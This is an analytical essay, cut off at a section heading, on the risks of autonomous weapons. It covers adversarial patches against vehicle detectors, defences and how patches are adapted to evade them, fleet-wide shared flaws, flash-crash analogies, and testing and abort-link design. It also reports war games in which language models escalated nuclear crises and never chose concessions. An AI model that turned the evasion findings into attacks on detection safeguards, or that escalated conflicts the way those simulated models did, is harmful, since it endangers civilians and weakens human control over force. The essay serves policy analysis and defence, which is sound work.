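Adversarial patterns have received the most attention, and their success rates vary widely. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports 100% success in a small indoor test that projected patterns onto 3D-printed scenes. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026), a patterned coating on a 1:18 model car succeeded 66% to 73% of the time, depending on the detector family.

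Attempts to fool image-recognition software succeed much less often in harder tests. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested printed patterns on a Jeep in the Californian desert, filmed from a drone mostly at about 120 metres. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested four car models on sale to the public against published methods for hiding road signs. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) describes a roof decal designed using only colours that the researchers' printer could reproduce.

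| Source | Result in easier conditions | Result in harder conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Hartnett and colleagues | Accuracy score fell from 71 to 2 with the pattern pasted into images | No effect in any frame with the pattern printed |
| Wang and colleagues | 52% average success in the original papers | 7% success on commercial cars |
| Shrestha and colleagues | 69% success in simulation at 19–30 metres | 4% in simulation at 50–63 metres, and none in 21 photographs of model cars |

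Patterns might still work from the air despite these failures. Hartnett and colleagues had modest detectors and a small budget. Shrestha and colleagues had only 21 photographs, so their decal's true success rate could be as high as 13%, which is consistent with the 12% their simulation had predicted. They also warn that a test on die-cast models is weak evidence about full-size vehicles outdoors.

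Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, cite an earlier study with better results for attackers. Printed sheets on the roofs of real cars, filmed from 40 to 60 metres up, cut the software's confidence to between 20% and 75% of its normal level. Lower confidence doesn't always mean a missed car, and the attackers had complete knowledge of the software. Strips laid around the car reduced confidence most in simulation, but the roof sheet worked better outdoors, probably because it moves with the car and stays in view.

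Distance explains much of the drop. A two-metre decal is only about 36 pixels wide at the image scale Shrestha and colleagues designed for, so the camera blurs away its fine detail. In one of Hartnett and colleagues' digital tests, changing the pattern's size by about a tenth cancelled its effect.

The success of these attacks also depends on viewing angle. Shrestha and colleagues' decal succeeded 29% of the time in simulation when the camera was almost directly overhead, and never when it was more than 60 degrees from the vertical. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) found that camouflage covering the whole vehicle body works less well from low angles, where the bare tyres make the vehicle easier to detect.

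An attacker also has to use one pattern in many situations. When Shrestha and colleagues designed a separate printable pattern for each of 24 images, all 24 succeeded, but a single decal designed for every vehicle and height succeeded on only 10 of those images. The software matters too, since the same kind of decal hid vehicles from one detection model 78% of the time and from another less than 2% of the time. Part of the 78% came from covering the roof, regardless of the pattern.

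Wang and colleagues also found that once the cars' software had recognised a sign, it remembered the sign until the car had passed it. A pattern meant to hide a sign therefore had to work at every moment when the software might recognise it, while a fake sign had to fool the software only once.

A weapon that stores targets in this way would be harder to hide from but easier to fool with a false target. Suppose its software makes 20 independent checks of an object per approach. A pattern that hides a tank in 90% of checks would hide it through all 20 on only 12% of approaches, but a pattern that makes a lorry look like a tank in 10% of checks would succeed at least once on 88% of approaches. Successive video frames are similar, so the real figures would be less extreme, but requiring several detections before an attack would clearly help prevent attacks on false targets.

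### What the defences cost

Adding camouflage to the training pictures takes little effort and works fairly well. Stein and colleagues used an image-editing AI to paint foliage and netting onto their existing pictures. The accuracy score on camouflaged vehicles rose from 56.8 to 69.9, with no loss on uncamouflaged ones. Drawing black bars across the pictures instead raised the score to 62.6. Even the better method recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to camouflage, and engineers have to know roughly what kind of camouflage to expect.

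Other defences look for a suspicious patch and remove it before the detector runs. Zheng and colleagues compared 11 defences using 94,000 images. Without a defence, patches reduced the average score for finding people to about 31, and the three best defences raised it to about 76. One of the three, PAD, takes about 30 seconds per image, enough time for a drone flying at 20 metres a second to travel 600 metres. NutNet was as good on average and takes less than a tenth of a second. But its lowest score was 56, and an enemy would look for the patches it handles worst.

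An enemy can also design a pattern to evade a specific defence. Xie and colleagues tried this against PercepGuard, which checks whether an object moves the way its label suggests. PercepGuard detected 61% of their ordinary patterns but only 3% of the ones adapted to evade it. Another defence, VOGUES, raised alarms about two-thirds of the time when someone held a plain umbrella, so an operator would soon learn to ignore it.

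PercepGuard failed partly because it judges movement from the same camera images that the pattern distorts. Reifschneider's system instead measures movement with radar, then compares how fast a boat is approaching the port with how boats of its apparent type normally approach. It flagged 94% to 95% of simulated attackers that looked like pleasure boats and headed straight for the port at 15 to 20 knots, while a check on speed alone flagged 12%.

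Combining the two checks also flagged 12.3% of real pleasure boats. A port with 200 of them a day would get about 25 false alarms. A patrol boat could investigate those, but an automatic gun that fired on every alarm would be intolerable. A patient attacker could also stay below both limits, but would then need at least 31 minutes to cover the last six nautical miles. Alternatively, the attacker could turn towards the port late and leave about a minute's warning. Reifschneider tested all this on recorded ship tracks with simulated attacks added, and has not tried it at sea.

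### How much it matters in battle

Adversarial patterns seem unlikely to determine whether autonomous weapons are usable. They work best at close range, but a drone usually must pick its target from farther away. At 20 metres a second, a drone covers the last 30 metres in 1.5 seconds, so a pattern that takes effect only then may be too late to save the vehicle.

Several sensors are harder to fool than one. A printed sheet that hides a lorry from an ordinary camera doesn't hide the lorry's hot engine from a thermal camera. But this protection depends on how the software combines the evidence. Reifschneider cites research in which corrupting a single sensor misled the combined system even though the other sensors were correct.

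Cheap disguises and decoys can make more expensive tricks unnecessary. None of the 420 hull patterns that Reifschneider tested made a drone boat look harmless, though some hid it in up to 29% of attempts. Houthi forces in the Red Sea have instead used fishing boats, sometimes with dummies as crew. Reifschneider assumed, without testing, that such a disguise would fool the camera. It could also fool a human lookout. Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post in 2022 that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles.

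Those who take the threat more seriously reply that a pilot who hits a wooden launcher may see splinters on the video and warn other pilots, while software without a communications link will attack the next dummy too. The software also can't recognize a lack of tracks in the mud as a sign that a tank may be fake. Large AI models that describe whole scenes in words might detect such clues, but none of these experiments tested one.

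Wang and colleagues' results support this reply. Their 7% is the average over 30 combinations of car, sign and method, of which two worked every time and 28 never worked. If weapons behave similarly, the average matters little, because an enemy will keep trying patterns, perhaps on a captured drone, until one works reliably.

Most of these experiments measure whether a pattern can hide something from the software. When it does, the weapon's owner usually misses a target and wastes a drone. Wrong strikes happen when the software mistakes something harmless for a target. There is far less evidence on how easily an enemy could cause this error with a pattern, but decoys cause it routinely. Attacking a decoy wastes ammunition, and if the decoy is beside an apartment block, the strike could also kill the people inside.

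DARPA calls the security risks of AI on the battlefield "largely unknown" and says nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings. Its SABER programme is building a team to attack military AI as an enemy would. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, says there is no well-developed way to check systems already in service for such weaknesses. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes tests on a ground vehicle with cameras and laser sensors, and on a drone with ordinary and thermal cameras. The attackers will get different amounts of information about each system and must consider several sensors at once.

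An open field trial that included human operators could settle much of the argument. One team would arrange real military vehicles, dummies and civilian traffic, and change its paint, netting and patterns after seeing each round's results. The targeting software and experienced drone pilots would judge the same video, filmed from realistic heights and angles. The testers would count missed targets separately from things wrongly identified as targets, and record how often the software and the pilots each repeated a mistake.

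In Woo and Lee's simulation, a random pattern on the roof cut the detector's accuracy score from 56 to 20, and a carefully designed one cut it to 6. Most of the drop came from covering the roof, so tests should also include a plain tarpaulin.

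## Can one flaw spread through a fleet or start a clash between machines?

A painted roof that fools one drone will probably fool every other drone with the same software. A coding error or a stolen signing key can also affect every copy of a weapon. These are common-mode failures, like the flooding of the backup generators at Fukushima. Even without a shared flaw, weapons can fail together if two sides' machines react to each other faster than people can follow.

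### A hundred copies of one weapon

Suppose an army sends 100 weapons on a mission and each has a 1% chance of failing. On average, one fails. If the faults are separate, such as a loose wire in one weapon and a cracked sensor in another, the chance that exactly k weapons fail is:

P(k) = C(100, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(100 − k)

Here C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k weapons out of 100. Adding up the chances of ten or more failures gives about one in 13 million. An army that flew the mission every day would see this happen about once every 36,000 years, on average. But if every weapon has the same flaw, and the conditions that trigger it arise on 1% of missions, the whole fleet fails about once every 100 days.

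| How the 100 weapons fail | Average failures per mission | Chance that ten or more fail | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | 1 | 1 in 13 million | Practically zero |
| All together, through one shared flaw | 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| In four groups of 25, each with its own software and flaw | 1 | About 1 in 25 | 1 in 100 million |

A tester who reported only the average failure rate would rate all three fleets the same.

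An enemy has good reason to look for shared flaws, because one flaw can work against every copy of the weapon, and the enemy can wait to exploit it until as many copies as possible are in the air. The 1% figure describes accidents, so it doesn't apply to such an attack. Scharre warns of "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons turn on their own side, and lists hacking and enemy manipulation among the possible causes.

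Using varied software reduces the risk of one flaw spreading through a fleet. But Vignard points out that weapons from different suppliers may interact in ways nobody foresaw, perhaps by firing on each other, and that testing them together is slow and expensive. The number of pairs to test grows quickly, from six with four types of weapon to 45 with ten.

Running several versions of the software makes it harder for an enemy to misdirect the whole fleet, but easier to misdirect part of it. Suppose an enemy has a 30% chance of finding a usable flaw in any one version. If the whole fleet runs one version, the enemy has a 30% chance of being able to misdirect every machine. With four versions, that chance drops below 1%, but the chance of misdirecting at least one group rises to 76%. An army that fears losing its whole fleet in battle should therefore prefer four versions, while a government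 that fears a single wrong strike could start a war might do better to put all its effort into securing one version.

These figures assume the versions fail independently, which is optimistic. In an experiment published in 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students separately write a program to decide when to launch an interceptor missile. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Weapons from different makers may also contain the same commercial computer or open-source code.

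### The flash crash of 2010

Stock markets offer the best-documented examples of machines going wrong together. On 6 May 2010, traders were already nervous about economic news from Europe, and by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers, according to *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a member of the US futures regulator, the CFTC. An investment firm then used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index and worth over $4 billion.

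The program sold at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. This rule works well if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers, but that afternoon high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were passing the same contracts back and forth. They traded more than 27,000 contracts in about 15 seconds but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to the official report quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

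This trading sped up the selling program. If 40,000 contracts traded in one minute, the program would sell 3,600 in the next. If fast traders doubled the volume by reselling to each other, it would sell 7,200, even though no new buyers had arrived. Other traders spotted the gap between futures and share prices, bought the cheaper futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. Share indices dropped a further 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, according to the final report listed on the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page. The futures price stopped falling after the exchange's computers paused trading for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return.

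Chilton concluded that there was no single culprit. The large sale was only about 1.3% of that day's trading in the contract. As far as anyone knows, the selling program and the fast traders' computers worked as designed, so testing each one alone would not have revealed the problem. Similarly, two weapons that each passed their tests could behave badly when they interact.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

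On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of trading in American shares, lost over $460 million because of an error in its own software. The US stock market regulator's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013), traces the error back nine years.

Knight had stopped using a program called Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. Power Peg filled a customer's order by sending out many smaller ones until a counter stopped it. In 2005 engineers moved the counter to another part of the system but never tested whether Power Peg would still stop. In late July 2012 Knight installed new software on seven of its eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The new software reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg.

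From about 8 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed these messages as alarms and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9.30, seven servers worked properly, but the eighth started Power Peg and kept sending out orders. Knight made 4 million trades in 45 minutes in response to 212 small customer orders.

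Managers saw a large position building in one account as soon as the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop trading, and the monitoring screen did not show the limit. Knight's unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion. If they grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in less than a second. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven healthy servers, which let Power Peg run on those too.

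Knight's loss involved no rival machine, so it is a better guide to faults within one's own fleet than to clashes between machines. The trouble began because one server differed from the other seven, and any army that updates its drones a few at a time runs the same risk. The attempted repair then gave all eight servers the same fault. A limit on a weapon's attacks is similarly useless if the weapon can keep firing until someone notices a number on a screen.

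### A textbook for $23 million

In April 2011, two sellers' pricing programs drove the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon to $23.7 million (Altmann and Sauer, 2017, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*). The book normally cost less than $40. Michael Eisen, a biologist who noticed the price, worked out that one program charged 0.998 times its rival's price and the other charged about 1.27 times. Each round therefore multiplied the price by about 1.27, which takes a $40 book past $23 million in about 56 rounds. Nobody bought the book, and one of the sellers eventually intervened.

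The same arithmetic applies to weapons that return fire. Suppose one army's weapons fire an average of 0.8 shots for every shot they detect, and the other army's fire 1.5. Each exchange multiplies the firing by 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, so one false alarm tends to grow until the weapons run out of ammunition or targets. If the second army's weapons fired only 1.2 shots, each exchange would multiply the firing by 0.96, and the fighting would slowly die out. The first army has programmed its weapons to fire less than they receive, but it can't learn which outcome will occur by testing them, because the outcome also depends on software that the other army keeps secret.

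### The flash-war argument

Altmann and Sauer fear that such an exchange could turn a crisis into a war, or make an existing war more violent. Others call this a flash war, meaning fighting that interacting machines start or widen before people can intervene. In a severe crisis, two countries might have swarms of armed drones close together, and competition might have led both to let their swarms respond without human approval. Each swarm's software would have a split second to recognise an attack and respond, because a swarm that waits may be destroyed before it can fire. The software might mistake glinting sunlight for a rocket's flame, or misread a sudden turn by the other side's drones. Either mistake, or a malfunction, could make the swarm fire.

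Officers had more time to check warnings of attack during the Cold War, when missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours. Altmann and Sauer note that both superpowers received false warnings of nuclear attack on several occasions, including once when someone accidentally fed training tapes into a warning system.

Vignard adds that someone could deliberately start a "flash conflict" through a cyber operation. If each exchange makes the next one larger, a single convincing false sign of attack might be enough, so the intruder would not need to control either fleet. A third country or an armed group could provide that false sign. Once the fleets exchanged fire, each government would have real evidence that the other had fired on its forces. Thorough security on one side would not remove the danger, since the intruder could choose the side with the weaker defences.

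War lacks some of the safeguards of a stock market. Exchanges can halt trading for everyone at once, and after the 2010 crash they cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, but nobody can undo a missile strike. Altmann and Sauer stress that countries, unlike traders, have no authority above them to enforce shared rules.

Other differences make a runaway exchange less likely in war. Computers can repeat a trade thousands of times a second, but a missile has to fly to its target, and each launcher holds a limited number. At 300 metres a second, a missile takes about three seconds to cross one kilometre and more than five and a half minutes to cross 100. Commanders of fleets 100 kilometres apart would have some time to think, so the argument for worrying about a runaway exchange is strongest when forces are very close together. It is also strong for cyber-attacks and jamming, which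 can act almost instantly and don't run out. Edward Snowden, the former US intelligence contractor, alleged that the National Security Agency was developing a system called MonsterMind that might strike back automatically at the source of an attack, and warned that an error could start an accidental war.

This kind of escalation also requires both sides to have such weapons, as Altmann and Sauer accept. Some supporters of autonomous weapons argue that they calm a crisis because they put fewer soldiers at risk, according to The Forge, an Australian defence website. There is some evidence for this, though it comes from a case in which a person made the decision and had time to reconsider it. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an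 unmanned aircraft.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, which is mainly about nuclear weapons, Horowitz (2026) thinks many warnings assume that armed forces will act against their own interests. Armed forces want weapons that work, and leaders want to control when a conflict escalates. Horowitz expects the greatest danger early in a technology's life, when people trust it more than it deserves. This reply is plausible for nuclear forces, where most governments have been very cautious, but weaker for cheap drones, which armies in Ukraine have put into service within months. Horowitz acknowledges that there is not yet enough evidence to decide between the two sides.

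Nobody has recorded a flash war. The known attacks by fully autonomous drones have been one-sided, including the Zaporizhzhia strike of July 2026, which *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) calls the first reported use of such weapons against civilians. In Ukraine, interceptor drones already fight attack drones, but Russia and Ukraine were at war before those fights began. Two large autonomous forces have not yet faced each other in a crisis between countries at peace, so the lack of a flash war so far is only weak evidence that one is unlikely.

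### What war games add

Without real cases to study, researchers have used war games. In one described in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), people played countries that had AI and autonomous forces, and the speed of those forces led to escalation the players had not intended. Players also changed how much autonomy they gave their weapons to show resolve. This could be dangerous because taking people out of the decision makes a threat both more believable and harder to withdraw. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially when an opponent is trying to de-escalate.

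RAND calls the study exploratory. A game like this can reveal a route to war that planners had overlooked, but it can't show how likely that route is, because the designers have to decide how fast the imaginary machines act and what they do.

More recent games use language models as players. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its own next move and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. Both sides acted at the same time. Their 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

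| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up. The most the models did to calm a crisis was to use less force.

Some of the games had a deadline, which is one way they resembled the conditions for a flash war. On an escalation scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, the highest level GPT-5.2 typically reached was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other details of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

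The simulation also included accidents, which occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more violent one. Only the affected model was told that the change was unintended. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident had worsened a choice that was already extreme. In one of those games, it had ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited". A malfunction or an intrusion would probably also do the most damage when forces are already close to all-out war.

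These results are weak evidence about weapons. Every game ended with a winner, which may have made concessions look pointless, and no human teams played the same scenarios for comparison. The models took turns as national leaders, whereas a drone's software reacts in fractions of a second and doesn't take politics into account. Their developers have since released newer models. The study is more relevant to governments that might ask a language model for advice in a crisis. Payne cites two earlier studies with similar results. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts, and Lamparth and colleagues found models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China.

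### Possible brakes

The most practical way to limit escalation is to separate defence from retaliation. A ship may have only seconds to shoot down a missile, but it seldom has to destroy the launcher that quickly. A navy could let its guns intercept missiles automatically and require an officer to approve any attack on the ship or base that fired them. In the example of the two armies, this would greatly reduce the number of shots each side fires at the other, so an exchange started by a false alarm would be more likely to stop. However, the launcher may fire again while the officer decides.

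Armies could also copy the exchanges by making a fleet pause after a set number of attacks until a person restarts it. Engineers would have to connect this limit directly to the weapons to avoid Knight's mistake. Drones without a radio link can't count each other's attacks, so each would need its own small attack limit, set before launch. A longer pause gives people more time to check, but a country that pauses alone may lose weapons to an opponent that keeps firing. The five-second halt in 2010 worked partly because it applied to every trader in that market.

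A hotline like the one Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban Missile Crisis is too slow to stop the first exchange of fire, but it might stop governments from escalating further. A government that says hackers misdirected its drones may not be believed, because it could be covering up a deliberate attack. Altmann and Sauer propose secure recorders, which they call "glass boxes", to store a weapon's sensor data and its communications with its operators. They suggest them for checking compliance with a treaty, but the same records might help a government show that a strike was an accident, provided an intruder could not alter them.

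Countries could also agree on how their machines should behave around each other. One model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, under which American and Soviet ships exchanged signals and notified each other of certain activities. Horowitz thinks it slightly reduced the risk of accidental conflict and suggests a similar agreement for autonomous systems. Under such an agreement, countries would share information about the systems they deploy, though they may hold back details that could help a rival improve its weapons.

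Countries could also keep swarms a minimum distance apart and forbid them to attack nuclear forces. The distance would give people more time, and other countries could check it by radar without inspecting any software. Altmann and Sauer doubt that any country with these weapons would accept limits that reduce its military capability so much, and they prefer a ban.

Nuclear weapons may be the easiest place to start. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use them. Horowitz suggests extending that principle to more countries, but expects resistance from any that fear losing their nuclear weapons in a surprise attack, because they would find an automatic response most attractive.

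## Can testing, safeguards and national rules make the risk acceptable?

Until governments agree on limits like these, each has to decide for itself whether a weapon is safe enough to use. A government can test the weapon, build in safeguards for when it fails, and make rules about who may approve it.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a weapon has a chance p of attacking wrongly each time it meets something it should leave alone. If the trials are independent, the chance that it gets through n of them without a mistake is:

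(1 − p)^n

Testers who see no mistakes in n trials still need an upper limit for p, the chance of a mistake in each trial. They usually choose the value of p that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time, so they solve (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p the answer is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The figure of 300 planted errors for a test of human crews comes from this rule of thumb.

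| Error rate to rule out | Faultless trials needed | Time at 100 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 300 days |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 82 years |

If the weapon makes one mistake during the trials, testers need about 47,000 trials, instead of 30,000, to rule out an error rate of 1 in 10,000. If engineers then change the software to correct the mistake, the earlier trials apply only to the old version, and strictly testers must start the count again.

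Even 1 in 10,000 may not be good enough for a weapon that meets friendly aircraft as often as the Patriot did in Iraq.

Simulation is the only realistic way to run the larger numbers of trials, since a computer can run 30,000 simulated encounters cheaply. But the results describe the simulated world, and engineers who overlooked something when building the weapon may well overlook it again when building the simulation. Testers still need enough real trials to check that the simulation predicts their results.

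A more serious problem is that the 3/n limit holds only for conditions like those in the trials. Suppose an army has shown in trials that its weapon errs less than once in 10,000 encounters. In war, the enemy makes one encounter in 100 involve something the testers never tried, and the weapon gets half of those wrong. Its overall error rate is then about 1 in 200, fifty times the limit from the trials. Another 30,000 trials of the same kind would not have revealed this.

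Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds* describes a trial that went wrong in this way. DARPA engineers spent six days teaching software to detect people, using Marines who walked around in front of it. On the seventh day they challenged eight Marines to reach the robot undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. The software had learned to recognise people walking and apparently little else, which the engineers discovered in one day because they let the Marines choose how to approach.

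Trials of that kind are good at finding weaknesses, but they don't produce an error rate. Nobody knows what share of enemy soldiers will use a cardboard box, and the share would rise quickly once the trick worked. An army therefore needs a large number of ordinary trials to measure how often accidents happen, and a smaller number of hostile trials to find out what an enemy could do.

### The F-22s at the date line

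Engineers can also look for errors in the software. At the rates Scharre gives for rigorously tested programs, the F-35's software would still contain between 2,000 and 10,000 errors. Teams of engineers at NASA reduced the known errors in the space shuttle's software to zero, but it had only about 500,000 lines, and Scharre thinks the same effort would be unfeasible for programs with millions of lines.

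Checking every situation is impossible too. A program that depends on just 50 yes-or-no conditions can be in about a million billion different states. A computer that tested a million states every second would need about 36 years to test them all.

Testing can miss serious errors. In February 2007, the computers on eight F-22 fighters shut down at the international date line, and the pilots had to follow their tanker aircraft back to Hawaii. Scharre describes the incident as nearly a catastrophic loss of the aircraft.

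Testers knew where the date line was but had not discovered how the software would behave there. Flights over the American mainland could not have revealed the flaw, but a single simulated crossing might have. All eight aircraft failed together because they shared the flaw, and they got home because the pilots could see other aircraft whose navigation still worked. A drone with no pilot and no radio link would not have had this help.

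Choosing the right tests can therefore matter more than running many. In *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) tried to make that choice more systematic. Working at CNA, a research centre that advises the US Navy, they collected 565 questions about risk from hundreds of documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons. They wanted the Pentagon to turn the questions into contract requirements for manufacturers and a checklist for commanders to use before a mission.

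Specific requirements are more useful than a general promise to act responsibly, because a tester can check whether a weapon shuts itself down after twenty minutes. But a list of requirements drawn from documents covers only the failures that somebody has already imagined, so a military also needs safeguards against failures that nobody has foreseen.

### Limits, timers and second opinions

Limits on area, time and targets reduce a weapon's opportunities to make a mistake. Suppose 3,000 faultless trials have shown that the weapon errs less than once in 1,000 encounters. If it searches an area with 500 civilian vehicles, it could make up to one wrong attack every two missions on average. If its commander confines it to a strip of land with only five, the figure falls to at most one every 200 missions. To get the same improvement from testing alone, the army would need 300,000 faultless trials.

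A time limit also keeps the commander's information current. Stumborg and colleagues warn that a long or wide-ranging mission can invalidate the risk assessment made before launch. For example, a bus may enter a strip that was empty when the commander assessed it.

The weapon can enforce a time limit by deactivating itself, and the law of landmines already sets a numerical standard for this. Under a CCW protocol of 1996, no more than one in ten anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery may fail to destroy itself within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup, typically a battery that runs down, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. A drone could also combine a timer with a short-lived battery. By the 3/n rule, testers would need about 3,000 faultless trials to show that the drone met the one-in-1,000 standard. Deactivation doesn't prevent mistakes before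 the time limit, and an enemy who knows the limit can hide until it passes.

Digital signatures protect the weapon against altered software, provided they cover the target list, maps and boundary as well as the program. The computer should also refuse old versions, because an intruder might reinstall one that carries a genuine signature and a known flaw. A signature proves only who approved the software, and approved software can still fail, as the F-22's did. Encrypted storage is meant to stop an enemy who recovers a wreck from learning how the next weapon will behave.

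A second sensor helps if it fails for different reasons from the first. Suppose a camera and a radar each mistake one harmless object in 100 for a target, and the weapon attacks only if both agree. If their errors are independent, the weapon attacks one harmless object in 10,000. If one error in ten has a cause that affects both sensors, the rate is about 1 in 900, or about 11 times as high. Requiring agreement also means the weapon misses more real targets. If each sensor independently detects 90% of them, both detect only 81%.

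Stumborg and colleagues also want records of where a weapon's data, software and parts came from, and of what it did in use. Records of use are hard to get from a drone that explodes on impact, because it has to send them over a radio link before it hits.

### The abort link's dilemma

An abort link lets a person stop a weapon when every other safeguard has failed, but an enemy can jam the link or send fake signals over it.

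Engineers can make it very difficult for an enemy to imitate the operator's messages. The operator's radio adds to each message a code calculated from a secret key and a running number. The weapon repeats the calculation and ignores the message if the codes differ. It also ignores any message whose number it has already received, so an enemy can't record a genuine message and replay it. Engineers have no comparable remedy for jamming, because enough noise will hide a genuine message from any receiver. Spreading the signal over many frequencies or aiming the antenna away from the enemy only makes jamming harder.

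One way to reduce the danger is to have the weapon accept only one command over the link, "stop". An enemy who stole the key could then disarm the weapon but couldn't choose its targets. The weapon also wouldn't need to transmit, so the link wouldn't reveal its position. The operator would have no picture from the weapon and might not know that it was failing, but could still stop it after a ceasefire, a report of refugees on the road, or the discovery of a software flaw.

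Designers then have to decide what the weapon should do when it hears nothing.

| Rule | If the enemy jams the link | If the enemy forges a message |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on until a stop command arrives | Nobody can stop a failing weapon | The weapon stops and its owner loses the mission |
| Stop when permission signals cease | Every weapon in the jammed area stops | A failing weapon may continue after its operator has withdrawn permission |

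With the first rule, the link is least reliable where an enemy is trying hardest to cause a failure. With the second, a cheap jammer becomes an excellent defence, which is what makers of autonomous drones are trying to avoid.

A compromise is to let each permission last for a fixed time. A drone flying at 20 metres a second takes 15 seconds to cover the last 300 metres to a vehicle with a small jammer, so a one-minute permission would be enough. Crossing a 10 km belt of jamming would take more than eight minutes. A ten-minute permission would get the drone across, but nobody could stop it during that time. A reusable weapon that attacks six times a minute could make six wrong attacks under a one-minute permission and sixty under a ten-minute one, if it carried enough ammunition.

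The best setting depends on the task. A drone patrolling a disputed border in peacetime should return to base when it loses contact, because a missed patrol does little harm and a mistaken attack could start a war. A strike drone sent against a known ammunition depot might reasonably continue. Scharre's "fail safe" setting, which limits an uncrewed aircraft to targets a person has already approved, falls between the two. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 similarly barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles from choosing their own targets after losing contact.

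Software has to carry out whatever rule is set for a lost control link. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link on a test flight in Maryland. It should have returned to base, but it flew about 23 miles towards Washington and entered restricted airspace before its operators regained control. The Navy blamed the software for the failure to return. Testers need to try the lost-link rule as often as any other function, including while someone is feeding the weapon a false position.

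### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09 makes some of these ideas American policy. It requires every weapon to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when and how to use force. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that this doesn't require a person to control each attack. A commander who studies the area, considers the law and decides to launch has exercised judgment even if the weapon then chooses its targets alone, so a drone without an abort link can comply.

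In the United States, senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before units receive them. The reviewers include under secretaries of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They consider, among other things, whether the weapon will keep to the time and area its commander intended and how well it resists interference. Supervised defences for ships and bases are exempt when an attack would leave too little time to respond. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

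In December 2021, nine years after the review was introduced, Stumborg and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet put forward a weapon that needed it. The prospect of a review may have discouraged poor designs, or developers may have kept a person in the loop partly to avoid the paperwork. Either way, those nine years provide no evidence on whether the reviewers would stop a dangerous weapon.

The directive is the Pentagon's own policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress requires only that the secretary of defence tell the defence committees about any change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days, and report each year until 2029 on which lethal autonomous weapons the department has approved and deployed. The president gave the Pentagon 90 days to make the latest update, which ended on 3 September 2026. If the Pentagon met that deadline,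 the committees should have received an explanation by early October.

### The Senate committee's text

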